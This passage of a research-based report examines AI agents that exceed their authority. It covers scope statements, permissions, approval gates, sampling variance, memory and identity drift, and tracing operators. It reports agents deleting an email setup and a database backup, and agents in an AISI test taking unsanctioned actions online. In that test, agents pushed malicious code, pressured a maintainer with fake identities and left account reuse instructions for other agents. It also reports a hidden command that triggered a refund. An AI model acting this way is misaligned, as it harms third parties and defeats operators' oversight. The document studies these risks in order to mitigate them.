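The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped less often in independent tests by Zhang and colleagues, exceeding its authority in 13.5% to 18.9% of runs, depending on the framework. Their tasks always had a permitted solution, while some of OpenAI's had none. The tests differ in other ways too, but agents may overstep more when they cannot otherwise succeed, which could explain the gap. If so, an operator who writes "keep trying until it works" would make overstepping more likely.

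### Stating scope and precedence

The easiest safeguard is to write down what a task does and does not cover. Qu and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code and three models, using 76 paired scenarios that differed only in whether they included a paragraph on the scope of the user's consent.

| Model | Out-of-scope acts with the paragraph | Out-of-scope acts without it |
|---|---|---|
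| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

In Qu and colleagues' larger set of 500 scenarios, where the wording and files also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points, down from 17.1 in the paired scenarios. They consider the larger figure an upper bound because they selected the paired scenarios by hand. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to what an operator can expect on average. Such a paragraph also helps mainly with limits that the operator has thought of. The choir secretary could write "never delete fee records", but only after realising that someone might ask to have them deleted.

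An operator can also state whose instructions count and which rule takes priority when two conflict. The choir's configuration could say that only the secretary may order deletions, and that an urgent question justifies a call during working hours. None of these experiments directly tested a written order of precedence. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a system message to label harmful text as untrusted, which eliminated misaligned answers in their tests. But their message identified the text to distrust, whereas an agent with an open mailbox has to work out who is writing.

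Ranking people is also the wrong remedy for some conflicts. In the CONTRA case of the unsafe command, the user's instruction would normally outrank a tool description, so a strict ranking would have led to the same result. But the description contained a warning the user would probably have wanted to hear. Under a more useful rule, the agent would report any such warning before going ahead.

### Narrow permissions and approval

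Permissions limit an agent more firmly than written instructions do, but only if every permission is narrow. Ash could not delete a single email, which would have done less damage, but its unrestricted use of the command line let it remove the whole email setup. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent erased both the live database and the backup stored alongside it, which would have survived if the agent had not been able to reach it.

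Human approval is most useful before acts that are public or hard to undo. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible actions taken without confirmation among that framework's risks. The best evidence for approval comes from comparing coding agents. Qu and colleagues found out-of-scope acts in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive products. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

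These figures probably overstate the benefit of asking. The products differ in other ways too, and the researchers tested them with permission checks switched off, so the permissive products lacked a protection that many users have. In a check of 50 runs, about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic scoring were not overreach. All these false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was among the most common sources of flagged acts in the permissive products but not in OpenHands.

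Zhang and colleagues found a weaker relationship in the same direction. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Consulting the user may still not be the cause, because the agents that ask may also be more careful, or some tasks may prompt both more questions and fewer mistakes. Agents that asked about one point could also still exceed their authority on another.

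That experiment used a simulated user who answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal. Real operators may be asleep or in a meeting, and Zhang and colleagues note that people may tire of confirming things. If the choir's agent asks about every email, the secretary will soon approve requests without reading them or tell it to stop asking. MJ Rathbun's operator similarly told the agent, "you respond, dont ask me". Requiring approval only for deletions, payments and public posts would leave far fewer questions to answer, and the framework can enforce that requirement even when the model doesn't ask.

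## Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run and over time

Even with clear rules, narrow permissions and required approval for deletions, an agent may handle a request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Sometimes the files and the request are identical, and the model produces different text by chance. At other times the agent's files have changed, often because the agent edited them. An operator usually can't tell from a single odd act which of these caused it, although the remedies differ.

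### How one random choice changes a whole task

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens.

Suppose a piano teacher has an agent that answers parents' emails, and a father asks why this month's bill is higher. In nine runs out of ten, the agent opens the fee ledger, finds two extra lessons and explains them. In the tenth, random token sampling leads it to search the father's old emails instead. The search adds a quarrel about a missed lesson in March to the context, and the model writes a defensive reply that mentions it. Because the context was now different, the agent's later steps would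 probably have differed from those in the other runs even if the software had always picked the most likely token from then on.

A long task has many such forks. If each step has a 2% chance of a wrong turn that the agent cannot easily reverse, about 64% of fifty-step tasks will include at least one. Those numbers are invented, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that variation typically builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it, and that an agent often cannot undo what it has done in the world.

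### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable AI systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

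error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, both quantities are summed over the set before dividing. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

As an example of the arithmetic, a run of the piano teacher's agent scores 1 if the agent explains the bill correctly and 0 if it does not, so the target is always 1.

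| Wrong runs out of 100 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues used a squared measure of this kind for programming tasks, where they recorded which tests the code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related measure based on probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

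Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These tasks tend to be harder, but difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared within single tasks. When the researchers split the attempts at each task at the median length, the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

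Long reasoning may still be a symptom of incoherence and not its cause. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons for an unusually long time has already gone wrong, which would explain both the length and the inconsistent answers. An operator would then have reason to check the result when a run takes far longer than usual for the same job.

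Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

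Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this only in a limited sense, because it compares runs with one another and does not examine what happens within a run. On the yes-or-no scoring in the table, an agent that carefully takes revenge in one run out of a hundred and behaves well in the rest would score 99% for incoherence, even if its actions in that one run were coherent throughout. MJ Rathbun's attack was a fairly orderly sequence of steps, whether or not the agent would have done the same on another day.

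The researchers also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which many of an operator's requests don't have. They expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards a badly specified goal, which they did not think their tasks involved. They did not investigate the mechanism behind the rise in incoherence. All the commercial models they tested date from 2025, so the exact levels may not apply to current agents.

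### Rare acts over many sessions

Sampling means that an agent may do something in one session that it would not do in the next thousand. If the chance of a certain kind of act is p in each session, the chance that the agent avoids it for n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one such act is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Each agent in the Columbia experiment ran about 400 sessions in a week, or 20,800 a year at that pace.

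| Chance per session | One agent, one week | One agent, one year | 100 agents, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2% | 88% |

If each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, an operator who watches the agent closely for four weeks has an 85% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would probably conclude that the agent is safe. But the operator can expect a session to go wrong within the year, and a developer with thousands of such agents in use can expect many such sessions. Nobody can predict which sessions these will be, or what exactly the agent will write and to whom. This is relevant to whether anyone deserves blame for what the agent does, but doesn't settle the question.

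The formula assumes that p is the same in every session and that sessions are independent, so what happens in one does not change the chances in another. Neither assumption holds for real agents, because they carry notes from one session to the next and the situations that provoke bad behaviour often come in clusters, such as a week of arguments with one customer.

Differences between agents also affect these odds. Suppose one agent in ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing the act because of its configuration, and the other nine never do it. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but a randomly chosen agent now has only about a 10% chance of committing the act within a year, instead of 88%. The agent with the bad configuration will commit it about twenty times in that year. An operator who has seen an agent commit the act once therefore has reason to think a repeat is more likely than the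 average suggests.

### A measured rate

In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that it gave to seven models on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

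The rate varied widely between models. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None were among the 44 that used the other five models.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the 8% does not apply to the products that operators use. Mistakes in some of the task instructions also led agents to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. These mistakes probably made the behaviour more likely, but they do not fully explain it, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

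The runs were also not independent, so the usual margin of error for 10 out of 122 would be too narrow. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in incidents. Four of the six affected the same organisation. Most of these evaluations had no internet connection, which removed most opportunities for such an incident, and Anthropic may have counted incidents differently from AISI. Even so, a gap of this size suggests that p depends heavily on what the agent can reach and what it has been asked to do. A rate measured in one setting is therefore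 of little use for predicting the rate in another.

### How an agent's own notes change it

The variation described so far would occur even if an agent started every session from identical files, but most agents don't. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent as a loop that reads itself, because it can edit the identity and memory files it will load in its next session.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, expresses this in two lines:

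a(t) ~ π( · | u(t), x(t))

x(t+1) = M(x(t), u(t), e(t), a(t))

Here x(t) is the agent's whole state at time t, including its files; u(t) is the task; and e(t) is whatever comes back from the environment. In the first line, the action a(t) is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the task and the state. In the second, M is everything that updates the state, such as writing a note. The action is one of the inputs to M, so a chance event can have permanent effects.

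In the piano teacher's case, the agent that found the old quarrel might end its session by writing "Mr Hall disputes his bills" in MEMORY.md. Every later session starts with that note, so an accident in one run out of ten influences all the runs that follow. The agent may treat the father's next ordinary question as a dispute and record that as well.

Rewriting also adds errors. Lewis notes that agents often compress their own histories, because a long memory file leaves less room in the context for the task. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. A note that "the Lees want short emails this month because of the new baby" may become "the Lees want short emails", and later "parents want short emails". Each summary looks reasonable next to the previous one. If each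 rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a particular qualification, that qualification has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty rewrites.

When an agent rewrites its memory, an error becomes part of the material for the next rewrite, whereas misreading a document in a fixed archive leaves the archive unchanged. Lam and colleagues add that false information can enter when the agent first stores what it reads, including text that an attacker planted. They analyse how such systems are built, but report no experiment showing how quickly the errors accumulate.

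### Agents that rewrite their own description

Drift may also affect an agent's identity file, as perhaps happened with MJ Rathbun. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulation to record edits to such files. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, live on a grid where water is scarce and agents die without it. Their characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent has an original identity profile that it cannot change and a current profile that starts as a copy. Both list the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals.

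The agents give each new memory an importance score from 1 to 10. When the scores add up to a set threshold, the simulation prompts the model with both profiles and a selection of important memories, and the model either revises the current profile or leaves it unchanged. The simulation also saves the profiles at fixed intervals, so the researchers do not depend on when the agents record a change.

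The agents added 111 moral boundaries over nine runs of up to 300 steps. The largest group (27) concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues varied the threshold for reflection in a second study of three shorter runs.

| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile, out of 25 | Average step of the first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
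| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

More frequent reflection led to more and earlier profile edits, as one would expect when agents can revise only during reflection. Only eight of the 75 agents in these runs changed their profiles, but some of the others may never have had the chance, because an agent could consider a revision only after reaching the threshold and 36 agents died during the runs. Each run also lasted only 40 steps, a number that an agent waking 48 times a day would pass on its first day.

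The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. Ruthless characters sometimes added boundaries that protect others, perhaps because the developer trained the model to behave decently. The reflection prompt, which shows an original self next to a current one, may also suggest that some moral growth is expected. In one of the nine longer runs, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries by a simple count, but only one when the researchers merged close paraphrases and counted just those that protect other people.

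Ng and colleagues note that they measured how agents described themselves, not how they behaved. An agent that writes a rule against making excuses may go on making them. One of the simulated characters, Hale, revised its profile five times in a single run without completing a trade. For operators, improvements in an identity file are therefore weak evidence that the agent is behaving better. The slight drift that Feng and colleagues found on Moltbook was in what agents wrote, not in how their profiles described them.

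### Whether undoing an edit undoes its effects

An operator who discovers an unwanted edit will probably restore the old file. Tallam tested whether this also restores the old behaviour. In a first experiment, GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. The edited version asked for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While the edit was in place, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence and chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a software fix to customers.

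| Condition | Strength of the decisive style | Match with the current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The ratio of the drift that remains to the drift before the reversal is:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The ratio of 0.68 means that about two thirds of the change in behaviour remained after the file was restored. However, the memory recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers. An agent whose file had never been edited might have answered the same way after meeting the same users. The experiment did not include such an agent, so the 0.68 may measure the effect of users' preferences more than the lasting effect of the edit.

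In April 2026 Tallam ran a pilot with 240 responses from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. Tallam compared each response with the same model's response under the original description, this time using two distance measures instead of a model as judge. The first counts the character changes needed to turn one response into the other. The second estimates their difference in meaning by comparing vectors, as Feng and colleagues did.

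| Distance in meaning from the original response | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |
| Average ratio of drift remaining | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Measured by character changes, the ratios were even higher, at 0.92 and 0.95. But the pilot's design cannot show that drift survives a reversal, as Tallam largely acknowledges. The "memory" was a fixed set of fifty short questions and answers about software, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, rather than something an agent had produced while the edit was in force. It would change the responses somewhat even without an edit, and the pilot had no condition in which Tallam restored the description and also cleared the memory.

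GPT-4o mini's responses also became shorter, averaging 1,580 characters under the original description and 575 after the reversal, probably in part because the stored answers were short. Tallam gives more weight to the distance in meaning because it does not depend directly on length. But a response a third as long usually leaves things out, which changes its meaning, so length can still affect that measure indirectly.

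The pilot also takes too little account of chance. It compares each original response with itself, which gives a distance of zero, but two responses to the same prompt can differ through sampling alone. Some of the "drift" in the table may therefore be sampling variation. Comparing the three original responses each model produced per task with one another would give an estimate of how much.

Tallam set the criterion for success two days before the pilot, but recorded it in a private repository, not with an independent registry. A planned study of 2,700 responses will add a condition with cleared memory and another with irrelevant filler text of the same length. Until those results are available, the better evidence that notes preserve an agent's character over time comes from Alisch and colleagues, who swapped memories the agents had written themselves.

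### Locking, recording and retesting

An operator can reduce random variation by paying for several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over a number of attempts, variance fell in proportion to that number. Actions such as sending an email can't be averaged, but a framework could have the model plan an action three times and proceed only with a plan that appears at least twice. If 1% of plans include a certain bad act, and the plans are independent, at least two out of three will include it in about 0.03% of cases. Planning then costs three times as much. Voting does little against drift, because a distorted note in MEMORY.md affects all three plans.

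The most direct protection against self-editing is to lock the identity file. The agents in the Columbia experiment could not edit their own SOUL.md, and an operator can get the same result by making the file read-only, provided that the agent's account does not have permission to remove the lock. The agent then can no longer correct a bad rule, so the operator has to notice and fix it. Locking SOUL.md also does not stop the agent's notes from drifting. Locking the notes too would prevent the agent from remembering new facts, such as a pupil's move to Wednesdays.

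Lam and colleagues propose a compromise in which software checks each new memory against trusted facts before storing it. This slows the agent down, and a strict check will also reject true information that contradicts the old. If the piano teacher raises her fees, the new price conflicts with every invoice on file. They also suggest letting notes expire, with a weight that falls with the time since the agent last used them:

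w = exp(−(time since last use / η)^κ)

The settings η and κ control how fast and in what pattern the weight falls. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note the agent has not used for 60 days keeps about 14% of its weight. That would remove a note about an old quarrel, but also one with the date of the annual recital.

A version history, which saves a dated copy of each file whenever it changes, lets the agent keep learning and shows the operator what it has changed. Storing the copies costs little, but somebody has to read the changes. Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing, so reviewing SOUL.md monthly is not enough if the agent rewrites its memory every night. Memory is also harder to review, because someone can read a note without knowing how much it will affect later behaviour.

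The operator may have to restore the memory along with the identity file to reverse drift reliably, and lose weeks of useful notes. Recording the source of each note would let the operator delete notes more selectively. Lewis found agents on Moltbook that had proposed a similar way to check their memories, based on the practice in Islamic scholarship of passing on a saying together with the chain of people who transmitted it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works for agents.

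Finally, an operator can test the agent at setup and repeat the tests later, as Tallam recommends, with a warning if the total change since setup becomes too large. The tests should run on a copy so that they don't leave notes in the real agent's memory. Each situation needs many runs, because a single different answer may be due to sampling. Thirty runs without a bad act are still compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. An operator would need about 30,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is 75 weeks of sessions at the Columbia agents' pace, and the agent would probably have changed again before the test was finished. Retesting can reveal a change in tone or fairly common misconduct. For rarer acts, an operator has to rely on limits that apply in every session, such as a mail tool that cannot send messages to strangers.

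## Finding out who runs an agent and what caused its act

When an agent harms a stranger, the stranger usually sees only an account name and what the account did. They don't know whether an agent or a person did it, who operates the agent, or which layer (training, framework, configuration, task or material it read) caused the act. Each question needs its own evidence, because proof that software wrote a post doesn't identify the operator, and the operator's name doesn't show whether a line in SOUL.md or the model's training led to the post.

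### Whether a person or an agent did it

Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as agents. This estimate evidently comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), whose headline figure is 54.8%, but Li measured something narrower.

Moltbook's instructions tell agents to check the site on a timer, at least four hours apart. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the times between posts:

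CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

| Timing of posts | CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The table covers only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, because the other 82% had posted too little to classify. The 54.8% is therefore a share of fairly active accounts, not of activity, and irregular accounts make up only about 10% of all accounts in the data. The 54.8% also includes people who prompt a real agent to post, whom Li's method cannot distinguish from people who write the posts themselves.

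An agent's timing can also be irregular without human intervention. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability q each time. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of its intervals is then √(1 − q), which is below the 0.5 cutoff for classifying it as autonomous only if it posts at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent told to post "if inspired" could easily post less often than that.

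A bigger problem is that a security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and the gap this left can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with nineteen intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 1.5, which counts as human-influenced even if its operator only logged it back in. (Li gives 44 hours as the length of the shutdown, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart.) Li describes removing intervals of less than a second, but not the one that spans the shutdown. In short windows after the restart, 39% to 48% of accounts counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight.

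Li uses the same shutdown to validate the method, but describes what followed inconsistently. One version is that irregular accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. The other is that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators came back. The restart had reset every agent's access key, so presumably no agent could return without a person's help. Li also acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the classification against.

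Li then traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. However, Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that started them. Four accounts picked at random from the table would include no autonomous ones about half the time, so the finding is weak evidence that humans started the themes.

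The evidence for human direction is better for four accounts that together posted 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One person or a small group almost certainly posted them with a script. A script can post as regularly as any agent, so regular timing does not rule out a human who decided what to post.

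Operators can also steer an agent without prompting any particular post. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed eleven Moltbook operators and surveyed 53. Fifty of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup during the period covered, usually the agent's last 30 days of activity, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. One interviewee had set his agent to write about food affordability, then broadened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. Another supplied his agent with theology and slug biology, and was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. A third didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned approval on the site and nobody flagged it as spam.

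These operators are probably more involved than most. The survey covered only agents whose output differed more than usual from other agents' output, and fewer than one in five of the people invited gave a valid response. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook does not record whether operators drafted or edited their agents' posts.

Classifying each act as either "human" or "agent" is therefore too coarse. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each act into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence is insufficient. These classes still miss some of the operator's influence. If an operator changes an agent's reading list every Sunday but never requests a post, the posts count as agent-initiated, even though the operator has done a great deal to shape them.

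### Finding the account behind an agent

Suppose an agent sends a small hotel forty questions a day about the same room. The hotel can see the messages but not who operates the agent. The vendor (the company that hosts the model) has the operator's account details but can't tell which of its many sessions is sending the messages. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose linking the messages to the account with a marker planted in something the agent will read.

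1. The hotel reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive string, for example an invented booking reference, into the hotel's next reply and notes the time.
3. The agent's software passes the reply to the hosted model, and the vendor's log stores the text together with the session and account.
4. The authorised body sends the string and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
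5. Each vendor searches its own log for that window. A vendor that finds the string can warn the operator, suspend the account, or release the operator's details if the law requires it.

If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authorised body has to guess where it will go next and leave a marker there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

In Chocron and colleagues' tests, exact search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a server's response if nobody was filtering the agent's input. Codes are usually lost before they reach the model, when the agent's software strips or summarises a web page. Codes in visible text and filenames survived filtering better than codes in hidden page data.

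An operator trying to avoid detection can have another model paraphrase everything the agent reads, which destroys any exact string. For such cases the marker is a combination of properties that paraphrasing tends to preserve, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech and a topic. The authorised body picks several properties at random from a list and writes them into the text. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions that show enough of them. The table gives results for markers of five properties.

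| What the agent was doing | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversing | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In "targeted rewriting", an operator who knows the whole list of properties, but not which ones the marker uses, replaces every listed property they find. This works well in conversations but damages the text. In a test with nine properties, it removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, so an agent running a scam would lose details it needs.

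The last column shows the rate of false matches, which matters most for anyone wrongly accused. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the right one. Requiring six of the nine properties lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. The result is a shortlist for people to investigate, as Chocron and colleagues intend. A second marker with different properties would shorten the list. At the 1.5% rate, if errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 10,000 conversations would match both times by accident, while the right one would match both times in 93% of cases. However, the errors would not be fully independent, because some people's conversations naturally show many of the properties.

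These are laboratory results. A language model wrote the conversations, no vendor searched its real logs, and the false match rate for hacking exercises is based on 150 sessions.

The method also fails completely for an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor has a log. Switching vendors is less of an obstacle. MJ Rathbun's operator rotated between several developers' models, but any marked message would still have passed through one of them. The request goes to every participating vendor, so rotation defeats the search only if the vendor whose model reads the marker has not joined or has already deleted its logs. Each vendor would still hold only part of the agent's history. The search also identifies an account, not necessarily the person using it, so a stolen key would lead investigators to the wrong person.

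When the harm is accidental, an authorised body might not need to plant a marker, because any passage the agent has read can serve as one if it is long enough and unique within the time window. A maintainer's comment on the matplotlib request would probably have worked, and could have led to the operator's account before the operator came forward.

Chocron and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of what happens without such a system. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

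### Registering agents in advance, and the cost to privacy

Alternatively, an agent could carry an identifier that links it to a registered operator. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and agent identity is one of its subjects. Looking up an identifier would be a much faster way to reach an honest operator than searching vendors' logs, but it depends on operators registering truthfully and keeping their agents' credentials safe.

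On Moltbook, an agent's linked X account may not reveal who wrote a post or how to contact the operator. Li found that 30.9% of the 18,651 X accounts linked to agents there had no followers, which suggests that people created many of them to link to agents. Before the January shutdown, the site's exposed database let anyone post as any agent, so a correct identifier would have named the registered operator even when somebody else had written the post. Lai and colleagues examined 845 agents with identifiable X accounts behind them and found no workable way to contact 17% of the operators.

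Making every agent traceable would seriously reduce privacy. Vendors would have to keep searchable records of everything each account's agents read. For a personal agent, this includes the operator's email, and so messages from people who never chose to deal with the vendor. A government could use the same search that finds a nuisance agent to identify its critics, by putting a marker on a page that dissidents read and asking vendors which accounts' agents had visited it. Even if a marker were put on a public page for a good reason, the search would match every agent that read the page during the period searched.

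Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit and record them, and run the search themselves so that the requester never sees unrelated sessions. They also want somebody to review a match before acting on it. These safeguards protect people only if the authorised bodies are trustworthy. Operators would have little chance to object, because vendors would keep the requests secret from them. Keeping logs for only a short time would reduce the risk, but vendors could then no longer trace older cases.

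### What an OpenClaw installation records

Once investigators find the operator, the operator's computer is the best source of evidence about what caused the agent's act. Gruber and Hilgert ran an early 2026 version of OpenClaw on a test machine, performed one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk made before and after each one.

| What investigators want to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
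| Who wrote to the agent, and when | Session transcripts, which for Telegram messages include the sender's name and ID |
| Which tools the agent used, and with what result | Session transcripts |
| Whether a timer started the work | The list of scheduled jobs and the history of their runs |
| Which model and permissions were in force | Backups of the main settings file |
| What the identity file and notes said earlier | File edits that the agent made, as recorded in the transcripts |

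The last row is relevant to the argument over who wrote the combative lines in MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md. The transcript records the new text when an agent rewrites a file with its own tools, but it does not record changes an operator makes in a text editor. If the transcripts are complete, a line that appears in the file without a recorded edit probably came from the operator.

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the agent's instructions as messages from a "user", so an investigator could mistake them for human orders. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, which stays on the disk. OpenClaw does delete its separate runtime logs once they are more than 24 hours old, and few victims will get an operator to copy them in time. These logs are useful for detecting tampering, because a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that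 somebody has edited the transcript.

OpenClaw also does not store the exact context that the model received, so investigators have to reconstruct it from files that may have changed since. The transcripts may contain the model's written reasoning, but Gruber and Hilgert note that several developers release only summaries of it, and that even full reasoning often leaves out what shaped the answer. So although a transcript can show that an operator sent no order before an act, it is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

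### Rerunning an event with one thing changed

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that reads a message with a hidden command to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out a decision made one step earlier, though it looks like the cause. According to the paper, when language models read transcripts to find the faulty step, the best accuracy on one benchmark was only about 14%. The paper instead proposes changing a step, running the later steps again and checking whether the outcome changes.

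Variation between runs complicates such a test. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause of a failed task if at least one of several replacements for that step leads to success. But if an unchanged rerun would succeed 30% of the time, at least one of five replacements that have no effect would succeed by chance in 83% of cases, and the method would wrongly count the step as a cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a better measure, the fraction of repeated replays that succeed, but this still needs to be compared with the success rate of unchanged reruns.

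*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the history up to one decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares repeated samples from the original and edited versions. It does not rerun the whole task, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. To test a line in SOUL.md the same way, an investigator could restore the context just before the harmful step, remove the line, and count how often the model still takes that step.

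*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined the causes of security incidents involving agents in two ways. It rebuilt the environment of each incident, changed one element at a time and reran whole sessions with five models. It also cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with the context unchanged and with each single edit. Compared with a neutral note, a note that gave the agent the relevant fact and its consequence reduced harm for every model. In the transcripts, the harmful step served the user's task and the agent had not recognised the danger.

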